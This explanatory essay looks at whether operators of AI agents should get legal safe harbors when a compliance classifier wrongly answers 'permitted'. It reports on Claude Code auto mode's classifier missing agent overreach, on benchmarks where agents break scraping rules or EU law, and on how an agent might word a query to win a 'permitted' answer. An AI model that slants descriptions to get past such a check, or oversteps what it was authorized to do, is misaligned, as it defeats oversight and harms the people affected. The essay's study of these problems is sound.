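# Safe harbors for AI agents that acted on a classifier's "permitted" answer

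## What happens when an AI agent acts on a "permitted" answer

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Agents that sell, hire and send messages often do things that legal rules cover. One way to keep them within those rules is to have them first consult a classifier, a model that takes a description of a proposed act and answers "permitted" or "forbidden". The classifier will sometimes answer "permitted" when the act is illegal, and an agent that acts on that answer will break the law. A safe harbor is a rule, fixed in advance, that removes some or all liability from anyone who meets its conditions. It is an open question whether the law should offer one to people whose agents relied on a mistaken "permitted" answer, and on what conditions.

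In a hypothetical case, a retailer tells its agent to raise spring sales, and the agent plans to text an offer to 10,000 past customers. Before sending anything, it submits the plan, with all the relevant facts, to a classifier, which answers "permitted". The agent sends the messages. A year later some of the customers sue, and a court finds that the messages broke a rule requiring businesses to get people's consent before sending them advertising. The court also finds that a past purchase does not count as consent.

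### The parties and the outcomes

The case involves three parties besides the agent. The retailer is the operator, the person or company that deploys the agent and on whose behalf it acts. The provider is the public or private body that runs the classifier. It could be a consumer regulator, a trade association or a software company, and the difference matters a good deal. The victims are the customers who received messages they had not agreed to. They took no part in the exchange between the agent and the classifier, and probably do not know it happened.

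Two possible answers and two possible states of the law give four outcomes.

| | The act is lawful | The act is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier answers "permitted"** | Correct permit: the offers go out and the retailer owes nothing | Wrong permit: the offers go out and the retailer faces liability |
| **Classifier answers "forbidden"** | Wrong block: the retailer gives up sales it was entitled to make | Correct block: the agent sends nothing and the customers suffer no harm |

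Safe harbors concern cases where the classifier wrongly answers "permitted". Wrongly blocking an act also costs money, but it rarely leads to a court case, because nobody has a reason to sue when an agent holds back. A provider that worries mainly about complaints can therefore protect itself by blocking more. How often a classifier makes either mistake depends heavily on what agents ask. It is also often unclear which "permitted" answers were wrong, because courts may rule years after the act, and they never rule on most acts.

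### What the retailer might be liable for

"Liability" covers several different consequences, and a safe harbor may remove one of them and leave the rest.

Criminal punishment is the most serious consequence. In American law, guilt usually depends on the defendant's state of mind. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues note in *Law-Following AI* (2025), an article on the legal duties of AI agents, that the Model Penal Code generally requires that a person acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. An operator whose agent asked the classifier first and got the answer "permitted" can use that answer as evidence that it had none of these states of mind.

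A civil penalty is a fine that a regulator or court imposes without a criminal conviction. It may apply even if the retailer intended no wrongdoing, and legislators often set it per violation. At a hypothetical rate of 500 dollars a message, the campaign would cost the retailer 5 million dollars, even if each customer was only slightly annoyed. Criminal punishments and civil penalties are both sanctions, which respond to a breach and aim to deter future ones.

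Compensation works differently because it goes to the victims and is usually measured by their loss. A customer who received an unwanted text loses the same amount whether or not the agent consulted a classifier first.

Finally, a court can order the retailer to stop sending the messages. The case for a safe harbor is weakest here, because the order applies only to future messages, and last year's "permitted" answer doesn't justify sending more after a court has found them unlawful. A narrow safe harbor might cancel the 5 million dollar penalty but leave the order and the customers' claims in place. A wider one might also cancel the claims, which raises the problem of who then bears the loss.

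### Where the classifier idea comes from

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Barry Weingast, a political scientist, used the idea of an institution that sorts conduct into punishable and not punishable to explain how a community could have law without police. Their paper *What is Law?* (2011) models a market with one seller and two buyers. The buyers pay in advance, and the seller can cut its costs by performing badly. Nobody can force the seller to do better, and a buyer can only refuse to purchase in the next period.

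As a made-up example, a seller charges each of two buyers 10, proper performance costs it 5 per buyer, and income in the next period is worth 0.9 of income today. Cheating one buyer saves the seller 5. If only that buyer stays away in the next period, the seller loses 0.9 times its profit of 5, or 4.5, so cheating still pays. If both stay away, it loses 9, so cheating no longer pays. With this price and discount, the same holds for any cost between roughly 4.74 and 6.43. The buyers therefore have to boycott together, but each has a private view of what counts as bad performance, shaped by its own business, and neither can reliably predict the other's.

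A third party solves the problem by labelling each performance wrongful or not wrongful, under rules that everyone can consult and expects to last. Each buyer then joins a boycott even when only the other buyer was wronged. If one buyer stayed out, the other would conclude that the arrangement no longer suited the first, and would stop boycotting too. Hadfield and Weingast derive several familiar features of law from this set-up. The labels must be general, stable, impersonal and open to new claims, because otherwise one of the buyers would have no reason to go along with them.

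In this model, the seller never faces the retailer's problem, because the buyers punish only conduct that the institution labels wrongful. A seller that avoids that conduct is safe, even if one buyer privately disagrees with the label. Wrong permits appear when one body answers the question and a different body punishes, as in the retailer case, where the classifier has no control over the court.

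*Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2025), an essay by Hadfield, Hadfield-Menell and Trivedi for the Knight First Amendment Institute, applies this theory to AI agents. They argue that nobody can load all the relevant rules into an agent beforehand, because laws and norms change and are general enough to leave gaps and conflicts in particular cases. Agents will therefore need a way to ask about rules when they act. The essay proposes Model Specification Institutions, which would gather citizens, experts or juries by democratically chosen procedures to write and maintain a document of standards. These institutions would produce training examples from the document and provide or support a service that answers agents' queries at runtime.

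In one of the essay's examples, a trade association sets up such an institution and commits its members to using agents that ignore political pressure when choosing suppliers. An official urges a retailer's agent to drop a supplier that opposed the official's re-election. The general wording of the document may be enough for the agent to work out that it should not comply. If the official alleges unfair labor practices instead, the case is harder, and the service might pass it to a human jury, or to a model that predicts what such a jury would decide and regularly checks its predictions against real verdicts. A state could also run such an institution, for example to let agents check whether a valid court order exists.

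If a court disagrees with a "permitted" answer, the proposal has no rule on whether the court should give the answer any weight, whether the retailer escapes a penalty, or whether the institution is liable for its mistake. The right rule probably varies with the kind of institution. A trade association can hold its members to stricter standards than the law does, but it cannot excuse a breach of statute. A state service that reports on court orders resembles an official register, which people ordinarily expect to be able to trust. A predicted jury verdict is a forecast, and Hadfield, Hadfield-Menell and Trivedi accept that nobody can always determine in advance how an act will be classified.

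A separate proposal, which Hadfield first developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, comes closer to an answer. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes "regulatory markets", in which governments license competing private regulators and check whether they achieve outcomes that the government has set. A company in good standing with its licensed regulator would be in good standing with the government. If the classifier's provider held such a license, the retailer could argue that the government should not fine it for following the provider's answer. The argument would not obviously help against customers, because the good standing is only with the government. Hadfield compares the licensed regulators to FINRA, the private body that regulates American securities brokers, which suggests that the retailer might still be fined. FINRA enforces its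 own rules, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, still acts against brokers that violate the securities laws.

### Why the operator answers for the agent

The customers in the invented case sue the retailer because they cannot sue the agent. A legal person has its own rights and duties, and can own property, sue and be sued. AI agents, unlike companies, are not currently legal persons. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) repeats a comparison O'Keefe made earlier with Ramakrishnan, that telling AI systems to follow the law is, for now, a bit like telling cows to follow it, since no laws apply to them.

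The law of agency is an older body of rules for one party acting on behalf of another. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) looks to it for guidance on who is liable when an AI agent exceeds its authority, but warns against treating such systems as if they were human. The retailer's agent did not obviously exceed its authority. It was instructed to raise sales and texted customers for that purpose, so the retailer is the natural defendant.

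Finding the operator may be harder in other cases. The retailer's texts presumably carry its name, but an agent that spends several days making contracts through its own accounts may leave no trail to its operator, who would then escape liability even without a safe harbor. Hadfield calls it glib to answer that the user is responsible, because the people who deal with an agent may be unable to tell who sent it. She proposes a public registration for agents, like the one for companies, that links each agent to someone who can receive a lawsuit.

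O'Keefe and colleagues would give the agent itself legal duties. Their proposal, Law-Following AI, is that agents should be designed to refuse illegal acts even when their operators order them, and that the law should require this at least in high-stakes settings such as government. An agent can act illegally only if it has duties to breach, so they suggest making agents "legal actors", which would have legal duties but no rights, and whose actions the law would attribute to them. They argue that duties make sense for anything that can reason about them and adjust its behavior. We blame the stabber and not the knife, but if a knife could perceive that a murder was coming and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. The proposal isn't meant to excuse developers or operators, who would have an additional duty to make sure that their agents follow the law.

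A classifier fits quite easily into this scheme. O'Keefe and colleagues consider, as one option, having a law-following agent judge whether an act is legal by predicting how a court would rule. The retailer's agent in effect obtained such a prediction from the classifier. They also want some way to distinguish a good-faith effort to follow the law from a rationalization, and a query made before the act, with the full facts in it, is at least some evidence of good faith. But they expect that even law-following agents will occasionally break the law, and they set aside the question of how to assign liability when that happens, which leaves the retailer case unresolved.

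It is not obvious what "escaping liability" would mean for an AI agent, which has no money to pay a fine and cannot be imprisoned. Hadfield points out that agents with full legal personhood would need assets or insurance to meet claims against them. Without personhood, an agent could still have its registration revoked by a registry, which would end its economic usefulness if businesses had to check registration before dealing with it. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that people should be able to cancel disadvantageous contracts that a lawless agent induced them to sign. A safe harbor would therefore mostly allow an agent to stay in service after an honest mistake.

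That could still matter a great deal to the customers because of respondeat superior, a doctrine that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. Some scholars want to extend it to AI agents and their operators. O'Keefe observes that it applies only if the employee has committed a tort, a civil wrong, so the agent must have had a duty and breached it. If a safe harbor provides that an agent which relied on a "permitted" answer breached no duty, the customers can't use this doctrine against the retailer either, perhaps unintentionally. If the safe harbor instead treats the act as unlawful but spares the agent the consequences, the retailer can still be liable. The law already draws this distinction for the King of England, whose acts can be unlawful even though he may be immune from prosecution. Anyone drafting protection for agents would have to choose between the two.

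### The case for protection and the case against it

The argument for protection starts from fair warning, the principle that people should be able to find out what the law forbids before they act. A retailer whose agent described its plan fully and asked the classifier has done about as much as anyone could want. Reading the rule more carefully may not have helped, since general rules leave gaps that only later decisions fill. The argument is strongest when the state provides the classifier, because it would otherwise be punishing people for believing it. Protection also gives operators a reason to let their agents ask. If a "permitted" answer protects nobody, while a "forbidden" answer leaves a record that a plaintiff can later produce in court, some operators will prefer that their agents never ask. Those agents would no longer receive wrong permits, but they would also lose the correct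 blocks. Human lawyers are not much of a substitute at this scale because, as O'Keefe and colleagues note, consulting one on every legal question would make an agent far less efficient.

The case against protection starts with the customers, who did not choose the classifier and could not correct it. If protection extends to their claims, they bear the loss from a mistake that earned the retailer its sales. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a principle from Ayres and Balkin that weighs against this result, which is that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. Protection may also make operators careless. A retailer that is protected by any "permitted" answer has little reason to question a surprising one, and some reason to pick the most lenient provider it can find. A single classifier might also give the same wrong answer to a thousand retailers in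 a week. If the safe harbor cancels only fines and punishments, customers can still sue, which answers most of the complaint about uncompensated victims. Carelessness is harder to address, and doing so depends on what the operator has to do to earn the protection.

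## How often a "permitted" answer is wrong

Whether an operator is careless to rely on a "permitted" answer depends partly on how often such answers are wrong. Tests of classifiers usually report two error rates: the share of forbidden acts that the classifier permits (m) and the share of lawful acts that it blocks (f). The retailer in the example, whose agent already has a "permitted" answer, instead needs to know the chance that the act is forbidden anyway (r).

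Calculating r takes one more number, p, which is the share of all the acts submitted to the classifier that are forbidden. Of all queries, a share pm are forbidden acts that the classifier permits, and a share (1 − p)(1 − f) are lawful acts that it permits. Those two groups make up all the "permitted" answers, so

r = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Suppose a classifier permits 11% of forbidden acts and blocks 0.4% of lawful ones. These rates come from two different studies of a commercial classifier that does not judge legality, so they are only illustrative. The table shows what would happen to 10,000 queries.

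| Share of queried acts that are forbidden (p) | Forbidden acts permitted | Lawful acts permitted | Chance that a permitted act is forbidden (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 of 100 | 9,860 of 9,900 | 0.11% |
| 10% | 110 of 1,000 | 8,964 of 9,000 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 550 of 5,000 | 4,980 of 5,000 | 9.9% |

The classifier is equally good in every row, but its "permitted" answers are wrong almost 90 times as often in the last row as in the first. A "permitted" answer from this classifier cuts the odds that an act is forbidden to about a ninth of what they were. Odds of 1 to 99 fall to roughly 1 to 900, while even odds fall only to 1 to 9.

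A "permitted" answer therefore deserves less trust in a riskier class of acts. An agent can rely on it more safely when emailing a receipt than when texting an offer to 10,000 people. A safe harbor that protected every "permitted" answer from an approved classifier would ignore this difference. Errors also add up even when r is low. An agent that carries out 1,000 acts a year that the classifier labeled "permitted" in the safest of these classes should expect about one of them to be forbidden.

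Wrongly blocking lawful acts has little effect on r. If the classifier blocked 20% of lawful acts instead of 0.4%, r in the middle row would rise from 1.2% to 1.5%. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to r. When 1% of queried acts are forbidden, a classifier that always answers "permitted" is right 99% of the time but catches none of the forbidden acts.

Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, propose design goals for software that checks whether AI systems comply with AI regulation. They consider a wrong finding of compliance especially serious, since it can lead to penalties and to the harm the rules exist to prevent. They therefore want a low rate of such findings, which they equate with high precision. These are different goals. Precision here is 1 − r, and in the table it ranges from 99.9% down to about 90% while m stays at 11%. A provider can't promise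 a particular r without knowing what agents will ask.

In some areas, a large share of the plans that agents submit could be forbidden. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents respect website rules against scraping, the automated collection of a site's content. With neutral prompts, the agents complied less than 5% of the time. If 95% of the scraping plans that agents submitted were forbidden, about two in three of the classifier's permits would be wrong. The test concentrates on prohibitions, so the forbidden share would presumably be lower across all the scraping that agents do. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) measures how often agents break EU law when users make harmless requests. Like *ScrapeBench*, it provides evidence about p, not about any classifier's accuracy.

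The formula treats m as fixed, which is probably too generous. Classifiers are likely to miss more forbidden acts where the rules are hard to apply, and agents may well propose more forbidden acts in those same areas.

### Error rates of a classifier in use

The rates in the table come from auto mode, a feature of the coding agent Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the riskier actions instead.

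Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results from March 2026. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions that agents had taken for the company's employees, and wrongly permitted 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. That 17% is only about nine actions, so the true rate of wrong permits could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In these results, "false positive" means a wrong block, whereas Marino and Lane use the term for a wrong permit.

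The same results show that blocking less lets through more forbidden actions. The classifier's first stage is a quick filter instructed to err on the side of blocking. Alone, it wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. The second stage reasons at more length about the actions the filter flagged. It clears most of the wrong blocks but also lets through some actions that the filter had rightly stopped. If 10% of queried acts were forbidden, r would be 0.8% with the filter alone and 1.9% with both stages. That may be a good trade for a coding tool, because a wrong block usually makes the agent retry once, but a provider of legal answers might choose differently.

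Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a larger study. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task in which they approved or rejected the agent's commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands and missed 11%. The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

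The testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than people working on their own code, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to human reviewers. Still, it weakens the idea that an operator who lets a classifier decide has taken less care than one who repeatedly clicks "approve". The study does not give a rate of wrong blocks, so the table uses one from March.

Auto mode's classifier judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorized it, based on the user's messages and the agent's actions. It does not judge whether the action is lawful, so none of these rates measure legal error. If the retailer had asked for the text campaign by name, it would have fully authorized the messages, but they would still have been just as illegal.

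In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, auto mode's classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier might treat that as permission to overwrite the code's stored history. A legal classifier would make a similar mistake if it treated a past purchase as consent to advertising.

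### Tests on legal questions

Researchers have also tested language models on legal questions, but they mostly report how well the models agree with people, and m and f can't be calculated directly from those agreement figures.

In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can tell if an AI system complies with the EU AI Act. They used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, such as software for credit scoring or screening job applicants. They steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach. Three people with legal training then rated each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely), and ten models did the same.

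The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median rating on all but 7 excerpts. Its agreement score was 0.86, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The weakest, o3 mini, scored 0.62. It rated compliance higher than the experts on 54% of excerpts and lower on fewer than 2%, so a classifier built on such a model would tend to give wrong "permitted" answers. Telling another lenient model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical reduced its leniency but made its ratings worse on every other measure.

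The leniency varied a lot between models. GPT-5 showed almost none, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly stricter than the experts. This matters for a safe harbor because two providers could advertise similar agreement with experts and still differ greatly in how often their classifiers wrongly answer "permitted".

Some wrong permits come from overlooking a single condition. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule about outsourcing the handling of personal data. A language model concluded that a company had complied because the company had published the details of the outsourcing and a list of the firms involved, but the model missed the rule's conditions about time. Such an error is hard for an operator to catch because the reason given is true but incomplete.

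### How much the wording matters

Ideally, a lawyer would give the same advice however the client phrased the question. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this, using 138 invented insurance disputes. Each dispute turned on the ordinary meaning of a term, such as whether a GPS unit counts as a car accessory. The study put each dispute to 15 models in nine ways, for example reversing the order of "yes or no" or asking whether the model disagreed that the customer was covered. The verdict changed at least once in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

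That figure makes the models look a little worse than they were. Some of the phrasings are confusing even for people, and most of the models were small or had received little training beyond predicting text. GPT-4, the strongest, gave the same verdict on at least seven of the nine phrasings in 125 of the 138 disputes. But when Purushothama and colleagues removed the four most troublesome phrasings, the verdicts were unanimous only a third of the time. At its best, GPT-4 matched the majority view of ordinary people in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

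If a provider had asked GPT-4 with all nine of these phrasings and permitted the act only when every answer was "permitted", it would have blocked nearly everything, because GPT-4 would have given a consistent answer in just 5 of the 138 disputes.

Other studies reached similar conclusions. According to Purushothama and colleagues, Jonathan Choi rephrased each of five legal questions 2,000 times and found that various models' answers depended considerably on the wording. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (2025) that subtle changes to a question could reverse a model's reading of a legal term, although they tested one small model on two terms and present the result as a demonstration. Sobel, Grimmelman and Stein conclude in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that language models are not yet fit for use by judges.

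How well a case is argued can also affect the verdict. The trade publication Legal Futures reported on a study of 20 models acting as judges, in which the stronger of two AI advocates won between 58% and 71% of cases on average. This is a problem for a classifier that takes its queries from agents, because the agent writing the query usually has a reason to seek a "permitted" answer. It could influence the answer without lying, for example by calling the retailer's campaign a notice to existing customers instead of an advertisement, when both descriptions would be fair.

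Models sometimes change their answer even when the wording stays the same. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested this on 500 American appeals cases in which the judges had split two to one. One model summarized each case with both sides' best arguments, and three other models were each asked 20 times who should win, with settings meant to remove randomness. Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43%, and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who compared pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in them, only differences in how they weighed the arguments.

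A provider can hide this instability by storing its first answer and repeating it, but that wouldn't make the answer more likely to be right. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these tests, so the figures probably overstate the problem in current systems. They are still a reason to require providers to report how stable their answers are, as well as how accurate.

### Why there is no benchmark for unsettled law

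To measure m directly, a researcher would need a set of proposed acts, the classifier's answer to each, and the correct answers. The correct answers already exist in settled areas of law, but in unsettled areas they become fixed only when a court rules, which in the retailer's case happened a year after the agent asked.

Researchers have had to use substitutes for court rulings. AIReg-Bench uses expert opinion, because the courts had not yet interpreted the EU AI Act. The experts agreed only moderately, at 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In one credit-scoring case, two experts gave the system the highest possible rating for compliance and the third gave it the lowest. A model that disagrees with the experts' median rating therefore isn't necessarily wrong.

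Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested models against real court outcomes, which are closer to what an operator cares about. GPT-4o picked the winner 54% of the time, Claude 3.5 53%, and Gemini 1.5 46%, all close to chance. But the judges themselves had disagreed in these cases, so the results are little guide to accuracy on the queries agents usually make, most of which will be much easier.

Applying the law can also differ from predicting what a court will decide. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that earlier researchers had run on judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy for a party did not, while professional judges did respond to sympathy. If a "permitted" answer is wrong when a court later forbids the act, a classifier that ignores what sways judges will give some wrong answers, even though one might prefer its approach on principle.

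Courts never rule on most acts, so waiting for their rulings would not entirely solve the problem. A provider could do better by paying independent lawyers to judge a random sample of its past queries, then checking their judgments against later rulings. In most cases this would still measure the classifier's agreement with lawyers, but it would do so on acts that agents actually propose.

### When many agents ask the same classifier

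An average error rate does not show whether the errors happen separately or all together. Suppose 1,000 retailers each plan the same text campaign, which is forbidden. If each asks a different adviser, and the advisers independently miss 11% of forbidden acts, about 110 retailers will send the messages. At $5 million per campaign, as in the earlier example, the penalties total about $550 million.

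If all 1,000 retailers ask one classifier with the same miss rate, and it always gives the same answer to the same question, there is an 89% chance that nobody sends the messages and an 11% chance that everybody does. The average number of illegal campaigns is still 110. But in the bad case, penalties total $5 billion and there are up to 10 million victims instead of about 1.1 million. A less stable classifier would fall somewhere in between, but it would treat identical retailers differently.

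Agreement among agents is also very weak evidence that a "permitted" answer is correct, because the agents may all have asked the same model. If they did, a retailer that cites a thousand other agents with the same answer has no more evidence than if it cited one.

Using a second model would help less than expected, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's tests, the models agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of answers, far more often than they agreed with the courts. The published rates imply that when Claude 3.5 picked the wrong side, GPT-4o did too about 77% of the time, compared with 46% if their errors had been independent. This may be because developers train their models on similar data, or because the summaries leaned towards one side. Agents would have the second problem too if they sent the same slanted description to two classifiers.

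Human reviewers may miss some of the same kinds of dangerous commands that classifiers miss. In the Anthropic study, auto mode let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of them. If the testers' errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16.

The provider of a shared classifier can correct a mistake for every agent at once. But the provider has to learn about the mistake first, and in an unsettled area of law it may not find out until a court rules on messages sent long before.

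## Reliance on an official statement as a defense to a criminal charge

Once a court has ruled that the retailer's messages were illegal, a prosecutor might charge the retailer over those it has already sent, if sending them was a crime. Ignorance of the law is generally no excuse, so the retailer's honest belief that it could text past customers would not help it. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defended this rule in 1881, arguing that excusing ignorance would encourage it. New York's highest court quoted him in *People v. Marrero* (1987), upholding the conviction of a federal prison guard who had wrongly read a gun law as exempting him.

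The rule also limits what a "permitted" answer can prove about the retailer's state of mind. Under the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1962), a model statute that many states have borrowed from, the states of mind that prosecutors must usually prove generally concern the facts, and knowing the conduct was illegal is not normally part of an offense. The retailer knew it was texting people who had never agreed to advertising, and that may be the only knowledge the prosecutor has to prove. Some offenses, including certain tax crimes, also require knowledge of the legal duty. For those offenses, an honest mistake about that duty defeats the charge, even if the mistake came from a private classifier. It is often unclear which offenses require this knowledge, and England (2024), in *The Mistaken Law of Mistakes of Law*, observes that the issue arises more often as criminal law grows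 more complex.

For most offenses, the retailer would need an exception to the rule. Courts were once reluctant to make one even for people who had followed official advice. In 1949 Maryland's highest court upheld a minister's conviction for advertising weddings, although he said the local prosecutor had told him his sign was legal. But in 1911 Missouri's Supreme Court had reversed the conviction of a released prisoner named White, who voted when he had no right to. He had shown his pardon papers to election officials, who told him he could vote. *The Mistake of Law Defense and an Unconstitutional Provision* (Chin, Fontaine and colleagues, 2014) recounts both cases and shows how two separate exceptions emerged in the 1950s, one in the Model Penal Code and one under the Constitution.

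### The Model Penal Code's exception

Section 2.04(3)(b) of the *Model Penal Code* protects someone who believed their conduct was not an offense and acted "in reasonable reliance upon an official statement of the law" that later proved invalid or erroneous. The statement must be contained in one of four sources:

- a statute or other enactment
- a judicial decision, opinion or judgment
- an administrative order or grant of permission
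- an official interpretation by the public officer or body legally responsible for interpreting, administering or enforcing the law in question

The Code's definition of "person" includes corporations where relevant, so the retailer could use the defense. A "permitted" answer might count as a grant of permission if the agency's rules gave it that effect. Otherwise it would have to qualify as an official interpretation. Alaska's courts have read similar words to cover only a formal interpretation by the chief enforcement officer or agency, not impromptu advice from a subordinate. A classifier's two-second answer looks more like impromptu advice, although the head of the agency could perhaps formally adopt the classifier's answers in advance.

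Reliance must be reasonable because the defense would otherwise protect people who had good cause to doubt what they were told. The Code does not define reasonable reliance, but it defines a reasonable belief as one held without recklessness or negligence, and it treats negligence as a gross departure from ordinary care. If courts apply the same standard to reliance, ordinary carelessness would not defeat the defense. The classifier's error rate still matters, so reliance should be easier to defend in a low-risk class of acts.

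Under section 2.04(4), the defendant must prove the defense by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning it is more likely true than not. This seems fair, since the defendant usually knows best what it asked and why it acted. An operator that records each query, answer and act should find the defense easier to prove than White would have, since White had only a conversation as evidence.

Chin and colleagues count nine states that adopted the provision more or less unchanged and nine others that modified it. Colorado, New Hampshire, Texas and Utah accept only written statements, and a classifier's stored answer might count as one. The Illinois Compiled Statutes require the interpreting agency to be "legally authorized to interpret such statute", so an interpretation from an agency that only enforces the statute may not be enough.

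### Three Supreme Court cases

The constitutional exception began with *Raley v. Ohio* (1959). The chair of a state commission investigating supposed subversives told four witnesses that they could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, and they did. But an Ohio statute gave witnesses immunity from prosecution over their testimony, which removed their right to stay silent. Ohio's Supreme Court presumed that the four knew this and upheld their convictions. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed all but one, on which it divided evenly. It held that a state violates due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment by the law, when it convicts people for using a privilege that the state had told them they had.

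*Cox v. Louisiana* arose from a 1961 protest in Baton Rouge, where B. Elton Cox led about 2,000 people to a courthouse to oppose the arrest of 23 students who had picketed segregated lunch counters. Louisiana law prohibited picketing "near" a courthouse with intent to influence the court. The police chief told Cox to keep the protest on the far side of the street, 101 feet from the courthouse steps, and Cox did. The state convicted him anyway and sentenced him to the maximum of a year in jail and a $5,000 fine.

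In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned Cox's conviction for demonstrating near a courthouse. The justices reasoned that a word as loose as "near" leaves officials on the spot to interpret it, and that protesters would justifiably rely on their interpretation. By directing the protest to the far side of the street, the police had in effect advised Cox that it was not "near" the courthouse. The police chief testified that he had not meant to give permission, but nobody had told Cox that. The Court limited its reasoning, saying that deciding how close a protest may come is very different from permitting murder or robbery.

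*United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973) extended the principle to ordinary business. The company had discharged industrial refuse into the Monongahela River, and an 1899 statute banned depositing refuse in navigable waters without a permit. The Army Corps of Engineers, which administered the statute, had long read it as covering only refuse that affected navigation. The Supreme Court held in 1966 that the statute covered pollutants generally, but the Corps kept its narrower reading when it revised its regulations in 1968.

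The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the discharges were illegal. But it held that the trial judge should have let the company present evidence that the Corps had "affirmatively misled" it, because the company was entitled to look to the responsible agency for guidance. The trial court still had to decide whether the company had relied on the Corps and whether that reliance was reasonable. Justices Blackmun and Rehnquist thought the reliance could not have been reasonable, given how clear the 1966 decision was.

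In both *Raley* and the chemical case, a competent lawyer could have discovered the official's mistake. Chin and colleagues infer that the law does not expect private citizens to know more law than officials do.

### Entrapment by estoppel and officially induced error

Lower federal courts usually call the constitutional defense entrapment by estoppel, a name the Supreme Court has never used. The government induces the act in ordinary entrapment, but in entrapment by estoppel it induces the belief that the act is legal. The defense differs from estoppel in civil cases because it ends when the defendant learns of the mistake. If an official wrongly tells a woman on probation that she may own a gun, the defense can prevent her conviction, but she can't keep the gun.

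Most federal courts require that

1. a government official
2. told the defendant that the conduct was legal,
3. the defendant actually relied on the statement, and
4. the reliance was in good faith and reasonable, given who the official was, the point of law and what the official said.

The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, also requires that the official had authority to give the advice and knew all the relevant facts. Many federal courts make the defendant prove every element of the defense, while Nebraska makes the prosecution disprove the defense beyond a reasonable doubt. Most courts apply the defense even to strict liability offenses, which require no guilty state of mind, because the defense depends on whether the prosecution is fair.

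The official must generally work for the prosecuting government. This leaves a serious gap in the defense for an agent that acts nationwide. If the retailer's agent consulted a federal regulator's classifier, the answer would probably not be a defense to a state charge, even if the state rule had the same wording.

Canada's equivalent is officially induced error. In *R v Jorgensen* (1995), prosecutors charged a video store owner with selling obscene films that Ontario's film review board had approved. Canada's Supreme Court acquitted him on other grounds, but Chief Justice Antonio Lamer wrote separately to set out the defense, and the Court adopted his account in *Lévis v Tétreault* (2006). The accused must prove six things:

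1. They made an error of law, or of mixed law and fact.
2. They considered the legal consequences of the act.
3. The advice came from an appropriate official.
4. The advice was reasonable.
5. The advice was wrong.
6. They relied on it when they acted.

Lamer would presume that an appropriate official's advice was reasonable unless it was plainly absurd. In *Lévis*, a company failed to pay a vehicle's registration fee after an official said a renewal notice would arrive by mail. Its defense failed because the official had only described the office's procedure and had not advised the company on what the law required.

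The Canadian remedy is a stay of proceedings. The court stops the prosecution but does not acquit, because the accused did commit the offense. A retailer with a stay would escape punishment without any finding that its messages were lawful, and its customers could still argue that they were unlawful. The American constitutional defense likewise applies when the prosecutor has proved every element of the crime. Both therefore resemble the kind of safe harbor that removes the sanction but still treats the conduct as a breach.

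### Three kinds of classifier

The outcome for the retailer would depend heavily on who ran the classifier. The table applies the elements of the American defense, including the two the Ninth Circuit adds.

| Element | Run by the agency that enforces the rule | Run by a contractor the agency has certified | Wholly private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government official with authority | Probably met, if the same government prosecutes | Disputed | Not met |
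| Statement that the act was legal | Met if the answer is clear | Met if the answer is clear | No official statement |
| Knowledge of the relevant facts | Met if the agent disclosed them | Met if the agent disclosed them | No official knew them |
| Actual reliance | Records can show it | Records can show it | Records can show it, but this does not help |
| Reasonable reliance | Usually the main dispute | Depends partly on the terms of certification | Does not rescue the defense |

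The six Canadian elements would probably sort the three the same way. The agent's query is some evidence that the retailer considered the law, and the later ruling establishes that the answer was wrong. The main difficulty is again whether an "appropriate official" gave the advice.

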